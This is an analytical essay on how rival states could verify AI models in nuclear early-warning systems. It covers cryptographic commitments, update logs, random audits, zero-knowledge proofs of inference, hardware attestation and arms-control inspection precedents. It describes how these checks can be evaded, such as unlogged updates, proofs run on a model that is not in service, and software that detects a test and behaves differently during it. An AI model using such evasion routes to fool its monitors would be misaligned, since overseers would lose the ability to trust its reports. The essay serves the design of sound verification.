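1. A's engineers choose a random number r of 256 bits and keep it secret.
2. They combine r with the model file m and compute the code c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function.
3. A gives c to B, which stores it with the date.
4. Months later, A opens the commitment by handing over r and m. B computes H(r, m) for itself and checks that the result is c.

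B cannot reconstruct the model from the code c, and A cannot find a different file that gives the same code. Finding two files with the same code would take about 2^128 attempts by the best general method, so a computer that made a billion billion attempts per second would need around ten trillion years.

The random number r matters most for small files. If a file contained only an alarm threshold between 0 and 1, to three decimal places, it could have 1,001 possible contents. If the code were made without r, B could compute the code for each one in a fraction of a second and see which matched. The random number also hides whether anything has changed, because two commitments to the same model look completely different. But if A loses r, it can never open the commitment, and B will probably assume that A is hiding something.

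State A would never hand over a real warning model, but it can reveal part of an update's record and keep the rest secret. Its engineers split the record into parts, such as the approving office, the list of exceptions and the model file. They compute a code for each part, using a new random number each time, and then combine the codes in pairs until only one remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. If the record has 1,024 parts, State A can reveal one by showing State B that part, its random number and ten other codes, without disclosing anything about the contents of the other 1,023 parts.

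A commitment only shows that A had a particular file by a certain date and has not changed it since. The file could still contain no model at all, a dangerous model, or a good model that A never installed.

### A log of updates, and random audits

One commitment covers one version of a model. To cover a series of updates, A can keep an append-only log, to which it can add entries but whose old entries it cannot secretly alter. The code for each new entry also depends on the code before it:

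cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where eₙ is a commitment to the content of the new entry. If A later rewrites the seventh entry, the seventh code and all the codes after it will change, and they will no longer match the ones that B has stored.

If A sent B a code after every update, B would learn the dates of the updates, which can reveal that A's system missed one of B's missiles. A could avoid this by making an entry and sending its code every day. Most entries would read "no change", but B would see only a steady series of random-looking codes. After a 13-day crisis, A could show B those 13 entries, and B would know that A had not rewritten them after seeing how the crisis ended. B would still not know whether the entries were true when A's staff made them, because someone could install an update and record "no change" the same evening.

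Websites use similar logs. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and after hackers obtained false certificates in 2011, engineers at Google proposed that issuers record the certificates they grant in public append-only logs. This works well partly because the main browsers reject unlogged certificates and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A log of model updates would have no such protection unless A's warning computers refused to run unlogged models, and B would have to trust A's claim that they did.

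The log would still allow auditors to check a random sample of updates. Suppose that it contains 20 updates from the past year, and the auditors examine the test records of five. If one of the 20 broke the rules, they have a 5 in 20, or 25 percent, chance of finding it. If three broke the rules, the chance of missing all three is

15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 ≈ 0.40,

so the auditors have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one. Examining ten updates would increase the two figures to 50 and 89 percent. Repeating the audit also helps. If A breaks the rules once a year, five yearly audits of five updates each have about a 76 percent chance of catching it at least once.

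Neither country should choose the sample alone, because A would leave out its bad updates and B would ask for the ones that came soon after its own missile tests. To choose fairly, each side can pick a secret number and give the other a commitment to it. Both then open their commitments, add the two numbers and divide the sum by 20, and the remainder determines which update to examine. They repeat this until they have five different updates. Neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's, and they can agree in advance that refusing to open a commitment counts as a failed audit.

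These percentages apply only to updates in the log. If A installs three untested updates and logs none of them, the auditors will not find them even if they examine every entry.

### Proving a test result

An auditor who reads the full test record of an update may learn which missiles the model misses. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a state could prove that the model identified by one code, when run on the test cases identified by another, missed no more than 80 of 10,000 launches and none of the 200 on a protected list.

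The program that makes the proof first runs the test and records the intermediate results. It commits to these numbers, which must satisfy equations that represent the rules of the calculation. Random challenges then combine the huge set of equations into a much smaller set of checks. A single wrong number would almost certainly make these checks fail. In a zero-knowledge version, the program also mixes random values into its answers so that they pass the checks without exposing the real numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates that a false proof has a chance of about 2^−103, or one in 10^31, of passing on each attempt.

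Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system AI companies could use to prove which model produced a response. It has produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which appears to be the largest model for which anyone has done so. Maverick is an open language model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters, and it uses about 16 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The proofs take 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). With FlashProve, one Nvidia H100 chip handles about 110 tokens per second. Each proof covers a request of 1,024 tokens, takes up about 19 megabytes, and can be checked in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000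 tokens, so proving has become much faster.

Solberg's own system produces proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters at 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. The system is therefore suitable for open models but not for those used in nuclear warning.

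*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token calculation took 15.7 seconds for a language model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. A model that classifies missile tracks is probably much smaller than either. If proving one event for a warning model took 15.7 seconds, a test on 10,000 launches would take less than two days on the same hardware. Showing a false-alarm rate below one per million would require 3 million harmless events. Proving those would take about a year and a half, or five and a half days on 100 such machines, which an air force could afford.

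Some methods need less computation because they check only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof takes 388 seconds. However, the method's proofs contain some of the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that checks a sample of a model's layers. Its tests include a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run.

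Checking only a sample of the calculation suits a customer who suspects a company of saving money by running a cheaper model, since that would change most of the calculation. But a government might be able to cheat on a warning model by changing a single number, such as the alarm threshold. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that under his sampling system's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. For a warning model, a state should therefore prove the whole calculation.

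Full proofs have a different weakness because they usually apply to a modified version of the model. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. FlashProve and Sable replace these calculations with exact whole-number arithmetic. In a test by Solberg, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of cases. In a warning system, a similar difference could move a track from just below the alarm threshold to just above it. A would therefore have to use the whole-number version in service as well, so that the proof covers the model it relies on. This seems practical, since Solberg's version runs about as fast as a common compressed version when it handles one request at a time.

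Zero-knowledge proofs are useful for rivals because B can check them on its own computer, with software its own engineers wrote, without sending anyone into A's warning centre. A can write its own program for making the proofs, although its engineers would have to be sure that the program does not leak anything. The two countries would only have to agree on the mathematics, the format and the test. The choice of test matters because a proof that a model passed an easy one would give B little assurance.

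### Joint test sets from invented data

If country A chooses the cases for testing its model, it can leave out the ones the model gets wrong. If country B chooses them, it can look for launches that A's model would miss. The two countries could instead build a joint test set from invented data, which would not contain either country's sensor recordings.

In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list shared datasets and evaluations among the measures for general-purpose AI models. They argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for states to cooperate on safety while withholding their work on performance. The separation is weaker for a warning model, because a list of the launches it misses would also help an attacker.

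Invented data is most useful for testing the people who approve updates. Engineers from both countries could write a public simulator for an imaginary country with its own satellites, missiles and weather. They would use it to build ten updates to an imaginary model and hide a serious regression in three of them. Each country's test office would then decide which updates to approve. An office that rejected three at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of picking the three bad ones. An office that approved all ten would have a weak procedure, even if its written rules seemed sound.

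This exercise would show how skilled the engineers are without revealing anything about the real warning model. A state could cheat by sending its best people, who may have little to do with routine updates. The organisers could make this harder by choosing participants at random from a list of the office's staff, if the state agrees to provide one.

Running a real warning model on the invented data is much harder. The model takes input from A's own sensors, so A would have to translate each invented launch into the right format, and B could not check the translation without knowing how the sensors work. Seeing a separate result for each of 1,000 launches could also tell B which kinds of exhaust plume the model missed. A single "pass" or "fail" for the whole set would reveal at most one bit of information. But B could find the model's limits by repeating the test many times with small changes,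 so the two countries should allow only one run per update.

The organisers should commit to the cases first, so that A knows they did not design the cases around its model. A should then commit to its model before the organisers reveal the cases, so that its developers cannot tailor the model to them.

### Showing which model is in service

A proof about a model does not show where that model runs. Song writes that a proof in his system is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". This hardly matters to someone who pays for a chatbot's answer, because the proof covers the answer. But a government could run a compliant model on one machine to produce proofs and use a different model on another to raise alarms.

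Hardware attestation is meant to show which software a computer has loaded. When the computer starts, a protected part of its processor computes a code that identifies the software and signs it with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the code with the one the owner declared. Anthropic describes a commercial use in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read a customer's encrypted data.

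*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, concludes that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and would be commercially useful. Companies could use such proof to reassure customers or regulators. A military warning centre is a much harder case, because the state that might cheat owns the building, controls everyone in it and can work on the computer for years with help from its national laboratories. The consultancy noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the stated protections of Nvidia's H100 chip do not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

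Song points out that attestation also shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer, including its master keys and its ability to keep secrets from leaking out of the chip. Russia and China would probably not want an American chip to sign statements about their warning systems, and the United States would have little trust in a Chinese chip's signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines hardware attestation with short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive examination of sample chips. The framework's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

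A valid signature would also cover only what the chip measured. If the alarm threshold or an input filter is on another computer, A could change it without affecting the signature. A could also leave the attested computer running and connect the alarm to a different one.

Attestation may be more useful to a state as a check on its own forces than as proof to a rival. If the state's warning computers cannot load a model without a log entry and two approvals, a commander cannot quietly install a half-tested version in a crisis. The rival benefits from this safeguard even if it cannot confirm that the safeguard is in place.

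### What missile and warhead inspections showed

States have been solving related problems with physical weapons for decades. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that no equivalent method exists for detecting whether an AI system will do harm.

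This is true of a model's safety but not of its identity. Any engineer can compute the code for a file and get the same answer. It is harder to confirm that the file presented for checking is the one the warning centre uses.

**Telemetry** is the nearest precedent for sharing test results. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union each listened to the other's transmissions, and in the 1980s American officials complained that the Soviets were encrypting too many of theirs. The 1991 START treaty banned encryption, with limited exceptions, and required each side to hand over its recordings and the information needed to interpret them. This helped the other side work out how much a missile could carry, which the treaty limited.

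New START, signed in 2010, had no such limit and required much less data. The two countries exchanged recordings of an equal number of launches, at most five a year, and each chose which of its own launches to share. The exchange was mainly a gesture of openness, and its legal basis ended when the treaty expired.

The START exchange shows that rivals will share real performance data on some of their most important weapons if both give the same kind of data. But each country could check the recordings against what its own antennas had picked up. Test data from a model can't be checked this way, because a model being tested in a closed room transmits nothing. The New START rule would also work poorly for updates, because if A could choose which five of its 20 updates to show, it would leave out the three that broke the rules.

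**Managed access** lets inspectors enter a sensitive site while the host protects secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms instead of seeing them all. These rules would cause a problem in a warning centre, because the inspectors would need to see the computers. States also have little experience of using the rules in a dispute, since no member of the convention appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that a state can demand when it suspects a violation.

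*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of work and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspections can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. Both works are about AI data centres. A government would have much better reasons to refuse a visit to a warning centre, because it could show a rival where to aim a cyberattack or a missile.

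Inspectors could more realistically visit a separate test facility. There they could watch engineers reject a faulty update to a dummy model, or switch a spare computer back to an earlier version while covers hide the real data. This would show that the staff can follow the procedure, but not that they follow it when inspectors are absent.

An **information barrier** is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. It comes closest to what a test of a secret model would need. Two projects developed such barriers for nuclear warheads and their materials.

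Britain and Norway began working together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, they swapped roles: Norway played a country dismantling a nuclear weapon, and Britain played the inspectors. Their prototype measured gamma rays from a radioactive cobalt source, which stood in for the plutonium in a real weapon, and gave its result as a green or red light. The project showed that a country without nuclear weapons can help design the equipment and inspection procedures without learning how to build a bomb.

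The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency's inspectors to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons. The equipment would check a few agreed properties, such as whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether it exceeded a set amount. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists measured a real weapon component while Russian visitors saw only the lights that showed the results. The measurements worked, but the IAEA never began inspections under the project, partly because the governments did not agree on legal and political terms.

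The inspectors doubted the equipment itself, because a device built by the host could have a hidden switch that turned the light green whatever was in the container. The host, in turn, would worry that a device built by the inspectors had a hidden recorder. The inspectors also could not take a device home to examine it after it had measured a real weapon, because it might contain secret data.

One partial solution is to build ten identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and several others to take apart. If the host tampered with only one, the inspectors would have just a 10 percent chance of using it for the measurement. If it tampered with all ten, they could find the fault in any device they took apart, though they might still miss one that was very well hidden.

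An information barrier for a warning model could be a computer in a sealed room. A would load the model, both countries would load the joint test cases, and the screen would show only "pass" or "fail". With whole-number arithmetic, two computers should give exactly the same result, so A and B could each bring one, accept the result only if the two matched, and destroy both machines afterwards. Comparing two radiation detectors this way would be much harder, because their measurements always vary a little.

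Software also makes one form of cheating easier, because a program can detect a test and behave differently during it, whereas a warhead's plutonium stays the same during an inspection. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. A could also load a good model that it never uses, and both computers would correctly show "pass".

### Checking from a distance, and the danger of getting closer

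Most arms control treaties rely at least partly on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a country uses to watch a rival from outside the rival's territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, copies the rule in the 1972 treaty on missile defence that neither side may interfere with the other's monitoring. The rule makes sense for large AI data centres, which need big buildings and a lot of electricity, but it would not help with model updates, which satellites cannot detect.

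Closer inspection creates a new danger, because a device that inspectors connect to a warning computer to read its software could also insert code or map the network around it. Even if the device only reads the software, someone else could later exploit the connection. The inspected state should therefore never allow a foreign device on the live system.

A could instead copy the model and let the inspectors check the copy on a separate computer. This is much safer, but the inspectors would have to trust that the copy matches the live version. Every precaution of this kind weakens the evidence about which model is in service, and negotiators should say so when they present an agreement to their governments.

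If an update is never logged, the warning centre's staff may be the only realistic source of information about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20 ways to check compliance with rules on AI, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on staff, such as whistleblower protection. Many of the technical methods still need to be built and tested against determined cheating. Staff who told a rival state about a hidden update would probably be committing treason, so they would need a safe way to report it to an inspector or parliamentary committee in their own country.

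### Which claims states could check today

The table ranks the four claims from easiest to hardest to check. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has tried any of these methods on a nuclear warning system.

| Claim | Best evidence available | How well a rival could check it | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state has an update procedure | Written rules, interviews, exercises with hidden faults | Fairly well | Staff may ignore the procedure |
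| A particular update passed its tests | Commitments, random audits, zero-knowledge proofs | Partly, if the state cooperates | The tests may be too easy, or the model may not be in use |
| The declared model is in service | Attestation and inspection | Poorly, and only for one computer at one moment | Another computer may raise the alarms |
| Nobody updated the model during a period | Daily log entries | Hardly at all | Staff may leave an update out of the log |

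The last claim, on which a mutual crisis freeze depends, is the hardest to check because it is about something that did not happen. To confirm it, B would have to know which model every relevant computer was running throughout the period. Checking the model only before and after a crisis would not be enough, because A could install a new version on the second day and restore the old one on the twelfth.

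States should start by checking the update procedure, since they can check it best and doing so reveals the least. They could then try a zero-knowledge proof on an invented model to find out whether their engineers can agree on a format. They should not delay these easier steps until a freeze can be verified, because that may never be possible.

Exchanging information that nobody can verify, such as written update policies, may still be worthwhile. A state that receives a false description loses little as long as it has not relaxed its own precautions.

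The same test shows when unverified information is dangerous. If A declares that it has frozen its models but B cannot verify this, B should plan any missile test as if A might have installed an update that morning and A's officers might not yet be familiar with the new version.

Even without audits, a state could include the latest code from its log in each half-yearly notice. This takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the model. If a false alarm later caused state A to put its bombers on alert, state B might suspect that A had staged the alarm as a cover for preparing an attack. A could open the log entry for a recent update and show that its engineers had recorded the fault before the alarm. B would then know that A had not written the entry afterwards, though this would not settle the matter.
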